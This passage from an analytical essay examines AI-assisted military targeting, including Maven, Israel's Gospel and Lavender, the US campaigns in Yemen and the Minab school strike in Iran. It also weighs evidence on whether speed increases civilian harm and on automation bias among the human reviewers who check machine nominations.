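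The way the corps measured progress probably mattered too. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project there and later led Central Command, held its leaders accountable for targeting efficiency rather than software milestones. The developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, and Probasco counts this freedom among the reasons they succeeded. A team that works this way will improve at whatever its commander measures. If Kurilla had also counted the simulated civilians the cell failed to notice, the same method might have reduced that number each cycle.

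Some of the time saved came from work that protected nobody. Probasco writes that without the software, the process is manual, inefficient and open to error at every step from collecting data to granting permission. Coordinates that pass automatically from an analyst to a gun crew can't be mistyped on the way. Speeding up this kind of work may lower the chance of harm, and objecting to all acceleration would mean giving up that possible benefit.

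### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is the best-known use of software that produces targets faster than people can. The fullest account of how the software works is a Washington Post investigation from late 2024, republished by the NZ Herald. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymously.

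Israeli intelligence had long kept a "target bank", a list of precise locations linked to Hamas and Hezbollah. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, in 2021, had argued in a book that AI could break through this "human bottleneck" in wartime.

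Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, mainly finds places. It combines results from hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media, and proposes coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. A former officer said such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each proposal before a senior officer adds it to the target bank.

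Lavender identifies people by scoring how likely each one is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses raises the score. Abraham (2024), whose investigation *‘Lavender’* for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 first revealed the system, reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects. The Conversation recounts reports that a third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when those people came home, often to their families. If that is right, one system was raising the third number in the equation while another was raising the first.

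Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine generated 100 a day. This was a boast that compared years of routine work with a machine running at full capacity. On 2 November 2023, less than four weeks into the war, the military announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, an average of roughly 460 a day. The historian Adam Raz calculated that Israeli forces were hitting about two targets a minute at the peak.

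Two people familiar with the operation gave the Post the most direct evidence of where the saved time went. They said that when the target bank ran low early in the war, the military used Gospel to refill it so that the bombing could continue without a pause. Without Gospel, slower analysis would at some point have forced commanders to slow the bombing or rely on less specific intelligence.

#### The dispute over 20 seconds

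How carefully people checked the results is much less certain. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one of Abraham's sources said officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure it was male. The Israeli military replied that the software is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

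The Post later found that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, which contradicts 20 seconds as a general figure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite that investigation in *What is Human in Judgment?* and conclude that the early claim about reviews lasting seconds was probably incorrect. They think the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept.

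But the same investigation also reports that, at the start of the war, the army reduced the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was a man, as Abraham's source had described. Twenty-second checks were probably not normal across the army, but they are quite believable for some units in some weeks.

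A rough calculation suggests that the army was not short of reviewers. The "target factory" had about 300 soldiers working round the clock. If a third of them were on duty at a time and half of those were vetting targets, they supplied 1,200 hours of review a day. For 460 targets, that is more than two and a half hours each, or about 80 minutes if they rejected as many nominations as they approved. The real division of labour isn't public, so these figures could be well off, but they fit Kahn and colleagues' interpretation better than the idea that the machine's speed left no time to check.

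#### Error rate and permitted deaths

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, +972 also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time and that the army used it anyway. The army also raised its limit on how many civilians could be killed for each target. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that in 2014 it accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. In the new war, it accepted about 15 for a low-level member of Hamas, according to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony. The New York Times reported a figure of 20.

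The limit on bystander deaths per attack probably mattered more than Lavender's error rate. If Lavender marks 100 people and is wrong about 10 of them, perfect software would spare those 10. But if attacks on the other 90 kill an average of two bystanders each, far below the reported limit, 180 civilians die even though every target was correctly identified.

Israel had the kind of software that supporters of selective acceleration want. It estimated how many civilians were in an area from drone footage and from the phones connecting to nearby masts. Such an estimate may be more accurate than a guess, but it prevents a strike only when it exceeds the limit set by commanders, which they had raised.

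The Israeli military says that its tools have, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. That could be true of an average strike, compared with the same strike planned on worse information. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, objects that the evidence points to a preference for speed over accuracy. RUSI adds that outsiders cannot fully check the reports unless the military opens its systems.

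Before the war, Unit 8200 used some of the labour it saved to change its mix of staff. It cut Arabic specialists, and by October 2023, 60 percent of its people worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of ten years earlier. An internal audit found that some of its language software misunderstood important slang, but the unit was losing people who could have caught such errors. Reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm, so a commander could not have picked out the algorithm's nominations for a second check.

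### Two campaigns in Yemen

The United States ran two bombing campaigns against the Houthi movement in Yemen in quick succession, with very different results. Under President Biden, it carried out Operation Poseidon Archer with Britain from January 2024 to January 2025. Operation Rough Rider ran from 15 March to 6 May 2025 under President Trump.

Airwars documented at least 224 civilians killed in Rough Rider, compared with 258 in all American operations in Yemen over the previous 23 years, including Poseidon Archer, according to Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* (2025). The Yemen Data Project counts 21 civilians killed in Poseidon Archer and at least 238 in Rough Rider. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, counts 5 and 208. The Pentagon's own review covers only three strikes, all in April 2025, but attributes 153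 deaths to them, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026). The three independent counts differ, but all show a large increase.

The number of American strikes cannot have grown enough to explain an elevenfold rise in deaths. The Yemen Data Project recorded 339 strikes in 53 days, more than in the whole year of Poseidon Archer. The daily pace was therefore at least seven times as high, but total deaths depend on the total number of strikes. Even if Poseidon Archer had only half as many strikes as the later campaign, deaths per strike rose more than fivefold. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a higher count of 930 airstrikes for the earlier period, which would make the increase per strike larger still.

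According to Airwars figures in Euronews' Arabic article *حصيلة صادمة* (2025), 33 strikes caused the 224 deaths. The campaign had about ten times that many strikes, so 33 is probably the number that harmed civilians. If so, about one strike in ten harmed civilians, and each of those killed almost seven people on average.

Two attacks account for most of that average, with 152 of the 224 deaths. A strike on the Ras Isa fuel port killed at least 84 civilians, and one on a detention centre in Saada killed at least 68, most of them African migrants. The other 31 strikes killed about two people each. Central Command said it attacked the port to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue. So many people died there because it decided to bomb a working port with tanker drivers in it. It hit its intended target, so a better object detector would not have changed the result.

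Several other things changed between the campaigns. Yemen Monitor's *Shocking Report*, citing Airwars, says civilian harm in 2025 was concentrated in crowded cities such as Sanaa and Saada, while under Biden it was mostly in less populated parts of western Yemen. The Guardian's *Trump promised peace but brings rapid increase in civilian casualties to Yemen* (2025) concludes from the casualty data that the administration had also relaxed earlier restraints, and notes that Hegseth's cuts to civilian-harm work had already begun. An investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, summarised in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, links civilian deaths to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm they may accept.

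AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because Central Command was already using Maven in 2024, during the campaign that killed few civilians. It may have contributed by making the higher pace possible. Wes Bryant, who used to lead civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon, told Airwars that it was nearly impossible to protect civilians as well as in earlier campaigns when striking at such intensity, in dense cities, with no partner forces and little intelligence on the ground. Of these difficulties, only the intensity has much to do with software. To separate their effects, an investigator would need to know which strikes began with a target nominated by software and how long people spent on each, and the military has published neither.

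### Why rivals push each other towards tempo

A force may want to spend the time it saves on checking, but fear an enemy that doesn't. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, describes an "AI arms race" among the world's militaries. A simple game-theory model shows how two armies could both end up acting faster than either wants.

Armies A and B each choose whether to use new software to check more or to strike faster. In each cell of the table, the first number is the result's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

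| | B chooses verification | B chooses tempo |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses verification** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A chooses tempo** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B verifies, A gets 3 by verifying and 4 by choosing tempo, since attacking faster lets it destroy B's guns before they fire. If B chooses tempo, A gets 1 by verifying and 2 by choosing tempo. Tempo is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose tempo and get 2, although each would get 3 if both verified. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs include harm to civilians only so far as an army cares about them or faces consequences for killing them.

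The trap depends on the payoff of 4 for being the only fast army. A hasty army wastes missiles on decoys, sometimes hits its own troops, and may lose allies after a massacre. Suppose these losses reduce that payoff to 2.5. A now does best to verify if the other army verifies, because 3 is more than 2.5, but should still choose tempo if the other army does. The game therefore has two stable results, with both armies verifying or both choosing tempo, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. An army that could prove it was holding back would then have a reason to do so. This is difficult to prove because the same software can serve either purpose depending on its settings, which an outsider can't see.

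This reasoning fits Russia and Ukraine, or a war between the United States and China, where each side can destroy the other's weapons if it finds them first. In such wars, faster attacks also leave the opposing leaders less time to find out what is happening. The reasoning fits Gaza and Yemen badly, because Hamas and the Houthis could fire rockets but could not match the pace of the air forces bombing them. Israel and the United States could therefore have slowed down at much less risk. Most of the evidence on civilian deaths comes from unequal wars like these, where the pressure for speed had other sources. Sariel wanted Israel to move ahead of its more cautious American allies, and Central Command wanted quick results against the Houthis, so an agreement between rivals would not have restrained either of them.

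### When faster strikes could save civilians

Supporters of speed can accept that faster targeting leads to more strikes and still deny that more strikes mean more suffering, because the fighting would usually continue without a fast strike. In their review of the debate, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) acknowledge that greater speed and scale might bring humanitarian as well as strategic advantages.

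The case for speed is clearest when soldiers are under fire. If a mortar is hitting a platoon, support that arrives in 5 minutes instead of 15 can save lives, so software that finds the mortar quickly is worth having. That argument covers only strikes of this kind, and gives no reason to hurry a strike on a man asleep at home whom an algorithm picked out from his phone records. Even under fire, there is sometimes time, as Cantwell's decision in Afghanistan showed.

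Faster targeting may also replace more harmful attacks. Suppose an army without good target data would shell a district 50 times, and a fifth of those bombardments would each harm ten civilians. That is 100 people harmed, compared with 54 from the 900 careful strikes in the earlier example. The 900 strikes are then much better, but only if the army really would have shelled the district and now stops. The war in Gaza is a reason not to assume this, because Israel had precise coordinates for thousands of targets and still dropped 900-kilogram bombs on some of them.

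The most ambitious reply is that speed shortens wars. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer casualties it will cause. But the war must be short enough to offset any rise in monthly harm. If a faster campaign harms 54 civilians a month instead of 36, a war that would have lasted twelve months must end in less than eight to harm fewer civilians in total.

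The record so far gives this reply little support. The Gaza war had lasted 14 months when the Post published its investigation, and Gaza's health officials, who do not separate civilians from fighters, had counted 45,000 dead. The war might have lasted longer without the software, but by then many of the additional targets were low-level militants, whose deaths were unlikely to shorten it much. Rough Rider lasted only 53 days, but it killed about eleven times as many civilians as the earlier campaign had in a year. Trump halted it out of frustration with the lack of progress, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Central Command reported a 69 percent fall in Houthi ballistic missile launches, and the ceasefire stopped attacks on American ships for a time, but by August 2026 the Houthis were attacking Saudi shipping and oil facilities.

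Better evidence would need a fair comparison. An army already introducing new software could draw lots to decide which similar units receive it first, and keep the rules of engagement and permitted types of target the same for all of them. It would record every target nomination, the time people spent on it, and the result. Investigators who didn't know which units had the software would then count the civilians harmed. They should compare monthly totals as well as harm per strike.

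Such a study would need about 1,140 strikes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 4 to 2 percent, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would need more if strikes by the same unit or in the same battle tend to have similar outcomes. Rough Rider, with 339 strikes, was too small, but the Iran campaign, with 13,000 targets, could have been big enough.

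Investigators could use the same records to test two of the replies. For troops under fire, they would compare how long help took to arrive and how many soldiers and civilians were hurt before it did. To learn whether precise strikes replace bombardment, they would need commanders to write down before each attack what they would do without the software, because almost any strike can later be made to look restrained by imagining a harsher alternative. The claim about shorter wars will remain harder to settle because nobody can randomly assign whole wars to be fought with or without the software. Planners could at least state in advance which targets they expect to shorten the war, and investigators could then count how many of the extra strikes hit those targets.

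## The Minab school strike, step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. American records still listed the site as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, although it was no longer part of one. The school itself was on an American target list, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Newser's *Iranian School Appeared on US List of Targets* (2026), so it was misidentified as a military target. Some early reports had instead treated the deaths as collateral damage from an attack on the base next door.

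The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives both Amnesty International's count of 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers. Military Times puts the total death toll at 168 or more, so state media may have mistaken a total for the number of children. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in March that Iranian authorities had given The New York Times a figure of at least 175.

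### What outsiders can check

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missiles. Eight munitions experts reviewed a video of a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. NPR (2026) reported that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March to establish how, rather than whether, the United States had made the mistake.

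The Pentagon has published none of the findings. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that, according to members of Congress, the general in charge submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since. An American official told Cohen that the report was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, Pentagon leaders planned to wait until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report had still not appeared on 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the campaign in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

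Anyone can check the satellite images and the school's website, but the public has only the word of unnamed officials for what happened inside the American targeting system. The fullest account is Bloomberg's investigation, republished by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on people directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. CNN's reports add important details from a handful of other sources. The two accounts are mostly consistent, though each may reflect its sources' interest in where the blame falls.

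### A school on record as a base

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the naval base in one compound. By 2016, a wall separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In December 2025, two months before the strike, dozens of people were apparently playing in the yard.

The American record did not reflect the change to the site. Central Command drew up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which also oversees the main target database. That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on analysts entering updates by hand. Its replacement, MARS, uses AI and is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier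 reporting on the databases, adds that Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

At least one analyst noticed the changes in Minab and recorded them in 2019 in a separate intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the main database, and the note never reached commanders. The DIA could have prevented the strike at this point by connecting the two systems or by giving analysts a quick way to challenge a target record. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon in a letter what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such doubts.

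According to The Decoder, people later reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database. Any of them could have corrected the record by looking at a recent photograph.

Reports differ on the age of the intelligence behind the strike. The New York Times put the imagery at seven years old, while CNN's sources said the intelligence was more than ten years old. An image from before 2016 might show a single military compound, which would make the error easy to understand, but one from 2019 would show the wall and the pitch, and the school would have been visible to anyone who studied it. Both reports could be correct if newer images were on file alongside an older label that nobody had reconsidered.

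### The last days before the attack

Once Trump had decided on war, analysts rushed to update records on thousands of sites. They began with mobile targets and those most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, according to CNN's July report, which Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026) relays in Greek. They left fixed sites until last because these do not move, and did not get to many of them before the bombing began. This order made sense for keeping coordinates accurate, but a building's use can change while its location stays the same, as when a school moves into a building that housed sailors.

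In both MIDB and MARS, the records on Iranian targets carried a warning that they needed an update before use, and a senior officer had to approve adding a site with this warning to the strike list. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two of them said the reason was "expediency". If this is right, these commanders had the clearest opportunity to prevent the strike, because the warning was correct, came before the attack, and required a decision from somebody who could refuse. But if hundreds of old records carried the same warning, it gave the officers no particular reason to worry about Minab.

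Bloomberg's sources said the site was then entered into the Maven Smart System with its old label and appeared on the list of targets recommended for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare such lists in earlier conflicts, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Military Times reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, ranked targets by strategic importance inside Maven, but how it ranked this site is not public.

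Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding defects in it, and people familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things that the contract does not cover. Commanders overrode a warning from the databases, and other staff were apparently reassured because they saw no warning from Maven. It is unclear whether the databases' warnings appeared on Maven's screens. Showing the date of the latest image beside every target would have given those staff a reason to ask questions.

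Another safeguard, target vetting, happens only if a commander asks for it. Intelligence staff then check whether the information behind a target is accurate. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it requested vetting. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site, after staff cuts at the Pentagon and a decision to leave the civilian-harm team out of the planning. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the programme Hegseth dismantled had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack.

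The remaining reviewers included imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. According to The New Indian Express, which follows Bloomberg's account, confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. A lawyer who reads that a target is a naval base will find little to object to. If five reviewers each had an independent one-in-two chance of catching an error, only about 3 percent of errors would get past all five. But if all five rely on the same wrong record, the error can pass every review, and a sixth reviewer hardly helps.

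The UN mission's account is partly different. It found that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without properly verifying it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, something more recent than an old database entry drew attention to the building. The mission also concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The bypassed warnings support this conclusion, but the high confidence that Bloomberg's sources describe fits it less well. The recklessness and the confidence could both be real if the officers who saw the warnings did not later review the target. The Pentagon's report could settle this by showing who saw which warning, and when.

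### The dispute over AI's part

Within two weeks of the strike, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that "Humans — not AI" were to blame. According to Newser's summary of their account, analysts missed changes in the satellite images and either overlooked the school or never entered it in the databases. Six months later, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed over-reliance on AI, old intelligence, haste and the staff cuts among the causes. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

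Much of this disagreement comes from treating different claims as one. In none of these accounts did an image-recognition program misclassify the school as a naval base. People had recorded the wrong label years earlier, or had failed to update one that was once correct. Maven's poor object-recognition scores therefore have little to do with the strike. The former officials and Palantir appear to be right about this.

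AI could still have contributed by making people less careful, as Bloomberg's sources allege. The former officials' accounts don't rule this out, because trusting a program too much is also a human error. Bloomberg's sources had worked on the inquiry, so they are better placed to know than those who spoke in March. But outsiders cannot tell how many staff expected Maven to catch outdated data, or whether any of them would otherwise have checked this site.

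The software may have mattered more by making so many strikes possible. If CSIS is right that Maven allowed ten times as many strikes in a day, planners without it might have had to choose about 100 targets for the first day. CNN's sources said analysts began by updating the records of the sites most likely to be hit first, and the Minab site was not in that group. It might therefore have been left off a list of 100, and analysts would have had more time to discover the school. But Bloomberg's sources say the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, so the site might have been included even on a short list.

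David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and nobody in the dispute seriously claims otherwise. Larry Lewis of CNA told O'Connor that deaths in past wars often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies the military's current tasks can speed up that kind of error.

### Would a software check have caught it?

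Change detection, which compares an old image with a new one, might have helped in Minab, but that depends on how old the imagery was, which is unresolved. A program that started from a 2013 image should have found the wall, the new entrance and the pitch, while one that started from a 2019 image might have found nothing important, because the school was already there.

Most military sites change in some way over ten years. If 600 of 1,000 targets triggered an alert and each alert took 20 minutes to examine, the work would take 200 hours, or eight hours for a team of 25. A force planning a war could manage that, but officers in a hurry might dismiss alerts this common, just as they reportedly dismissed the databases' warnings.

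A check against public maps would probably have worked better. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Such a check needs no old image and uses information from outside the military's own records. It would have worked only if the map showed the school in the right place. But the school had a website and was active on social media, so a broader search had a good chance of finding it. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check does a similar search, but it is not known whether anyone ran it on Minab.

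Map alerts would also be rarer. If 30 of the 1,000 targets had a school or hospital on or beside them, one person could examine all 30 in ten hours. The display would have to distinguish a school next to the target from a school that is the target. In Minab the base was so close to the school that an officer might have misread the alert as a warning about a neighbouring school and only chosen a smaller weapon.

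Somebody would still have had to act on the alert, but it would probably have stopped the strike even in the rush of late February. A commander can approve a record marked "outdated" by assuming that little has changed, but would find it much harder to approve one marked "elementary school" without looking at a photograph. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers.

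### Would more time have caught it?

A slower process that used the same database in the same way would probably have failed too. The wrong label had stayed in the database for years before the war, when nobody needed 1,000 targets in a day. Giving reviewers an extra hour to reread the record would have helped little, because every part of it described the site as a base.

More time would have helped if analysts had spent it on new photographs. CNN's sources say they did not finish that work. If 2,000 fixed sites had each needed an hour of review, 50 imagery analysts working eight hours a day would have finished in five days. The harder part might have been finding enough analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people for it. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing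 to verify its intelligence.

Planners could have gained those five days without delaying the whole war. They could have attacked the missile sites and aircraft whose records were up to date, and left every unchecked building off the list until somebody had looked at a recent picture. Some real bases would have survived the first day, and the Revolutionary Guard might have used them to strike back. But the planners had little reason to count on destroying a naval headquarters at an address that nobody had properly checked for years.

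## Whether a human reviewer catches the machine's mistakes

Before the Minab strike, some Central Command staff reportedly assumed that Maven would warn them about outdated intelligence, but it did not. Psychologists call this form of automation bias, missing a problem because a machine gave no warning, an error of omission. The other form, following a machine's wrong advice, is an error of commission.

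A rule that a person must approve every strike protects civilians only if that person notices enough of the targets the machine has wrongly nominated. The evidence on how often people notice these errors comes from laboratory experiments, surveys and a few well-documented accidents.

### Why people check accurate machines less

Much of the early research used flight simulators. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe an experiment from the 1990s by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues. Participants with a computer aid noticed 59 percent of the problems that the aid failed to announce, while participants without one noticed 97 percent of them. The experimenters had told the first group that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

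A small 1992 NASA study tested errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice. An electronic checklist advised crews to shut down one engine, although the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three quarters of these crews shut down the engine it named, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. Recordings showed that the crews with the electronic checklist also discussed less information before deciding.

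More accurate software can make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite in their West Point study, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is probably because someone checking a very accurate system almost always confirms right answers, so checking comes to seem pointless. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. He became so comfortable with it that he missed motorway exits while busy with emails and calls.

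A more accurate program may still be worth having even if it makes its reviewer complacent. Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 nominations wrong and an alert reviewer catches 80 of them, so 20 wrong attacks go ahead. A better program gets only 10 wrong, but the reviewer has grown complacent and catches just one, so nine wrong attacks go ahead. If the better program is then used on unfamiliar terrain and its errors climb to 100, a reviewer who still catches only a tenth of them will let 90 wrong attacks go ahead.

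### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the most direct test of automation bias in a military group in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They gave 236 cadets a test that members of the public in nine countries had taken in 2022. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary, judging by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with ten or seven seconds for each. The easier pictures showed enough to work out the answer, while the harder ones could hide one of the three features completely.

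After the first answer, participants usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The experimenters varied at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages look low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, knowledge of AI and other differences.

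Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would mean the cadets were as prone to algorithm aversion as the civilians. This figure probably exaggerates how much people distrusted the AI, because it seems to include everyone who kept their answer after right advice, even if that answer was already right. The cadets had 229 responses counted as aversion in 516 trials. If the advice was right in about half of the trials, they would have shown aversion in almost nine in ten trials with right advice, which is hard to believe of people who had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly.

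The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the experimenters described the source as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the civilians changed theirs. Relying more on tested systems is sensible, but it protects people only if the tests are realistic.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. In their analysis, the cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may explain the difference, such as the kind of person who chooses West Point. They also took the test three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had become familiar.

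The experiment has other limits. Cadets are not experienced targeting officers, and matching an aircraft to a guide is far simpler than judging whether a driver is carrying a bomb. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, the kind of mistake officials describe in the Minab case, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer.

### Experiments with other groups

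The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), of 9,000 adults in countries including the United States, China, Russia and France. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think the middle group's rate was highest because people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand the technology.

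These rates measure how often people changed their answers, but not how often they were wrong to do so. Someone who rarely switches will ignore good advice as well as bad. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly, so the results for the top of the scale are based on few people. Difficulty had a clearer effect. People relied on advice more in the harder rounds, and less if they had done well in the practice rounds.

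*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference in two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. Participants saw eight pictures for about two thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

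When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online, where it was worse than chance. People changed their answers even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible and the experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Making the robot more human hardly mattered in the online version, where people changed their answers 65 percent of the time for a machine that displayed its answer in a text box and 68 percent for a talking humanoid.

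The results are not directly comparable with West Point's because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the machine's advice differed from a person's first answer, whereas the West Point rates for wrong advice include people who had already given the same wrong answer. The tasks also differed in a way that matters for targeting. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory of a picture. Those participants were more likely to keep their first answer if they felt sure of it.

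Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real targeting, and their participants were not soldiers. An analyst who can replay a drone video would probably resist wrong advice better. An officer who sees only a suspicion score based on a man's phone records has less to check it against, and is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. Both sets of experiments may also understate complacency, because wrong advice or disagreement came up about half the time. People would have more reason to stop checking a working system that is usually right.

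Surveys of military attitudes are more reassuring. Kahn and colleagues cite Paul Lushenko's research, some of it with Robert Sparrow, which found that some American cadets and military personnel trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about how to use and oversee it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI and human advisers on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people's stated trust in AI may not predict how they act. For example, someone who would never take moral advice from a computer might still accept its claim that a truck is a rocket launcher.

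### The Vincennes and the Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, an air-defence system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. Writers on automation have drawn opposite lessons from the case. French and Lindsay say that Aegis mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and the crew believed it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew did not recognise this.

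The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system collected accurate data but was not designed to identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to do that. A sailor picked up a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft at the airport the flight had just left, and reported an F-14. Another sailor then repeatedly warned that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own screen showed it climbing.

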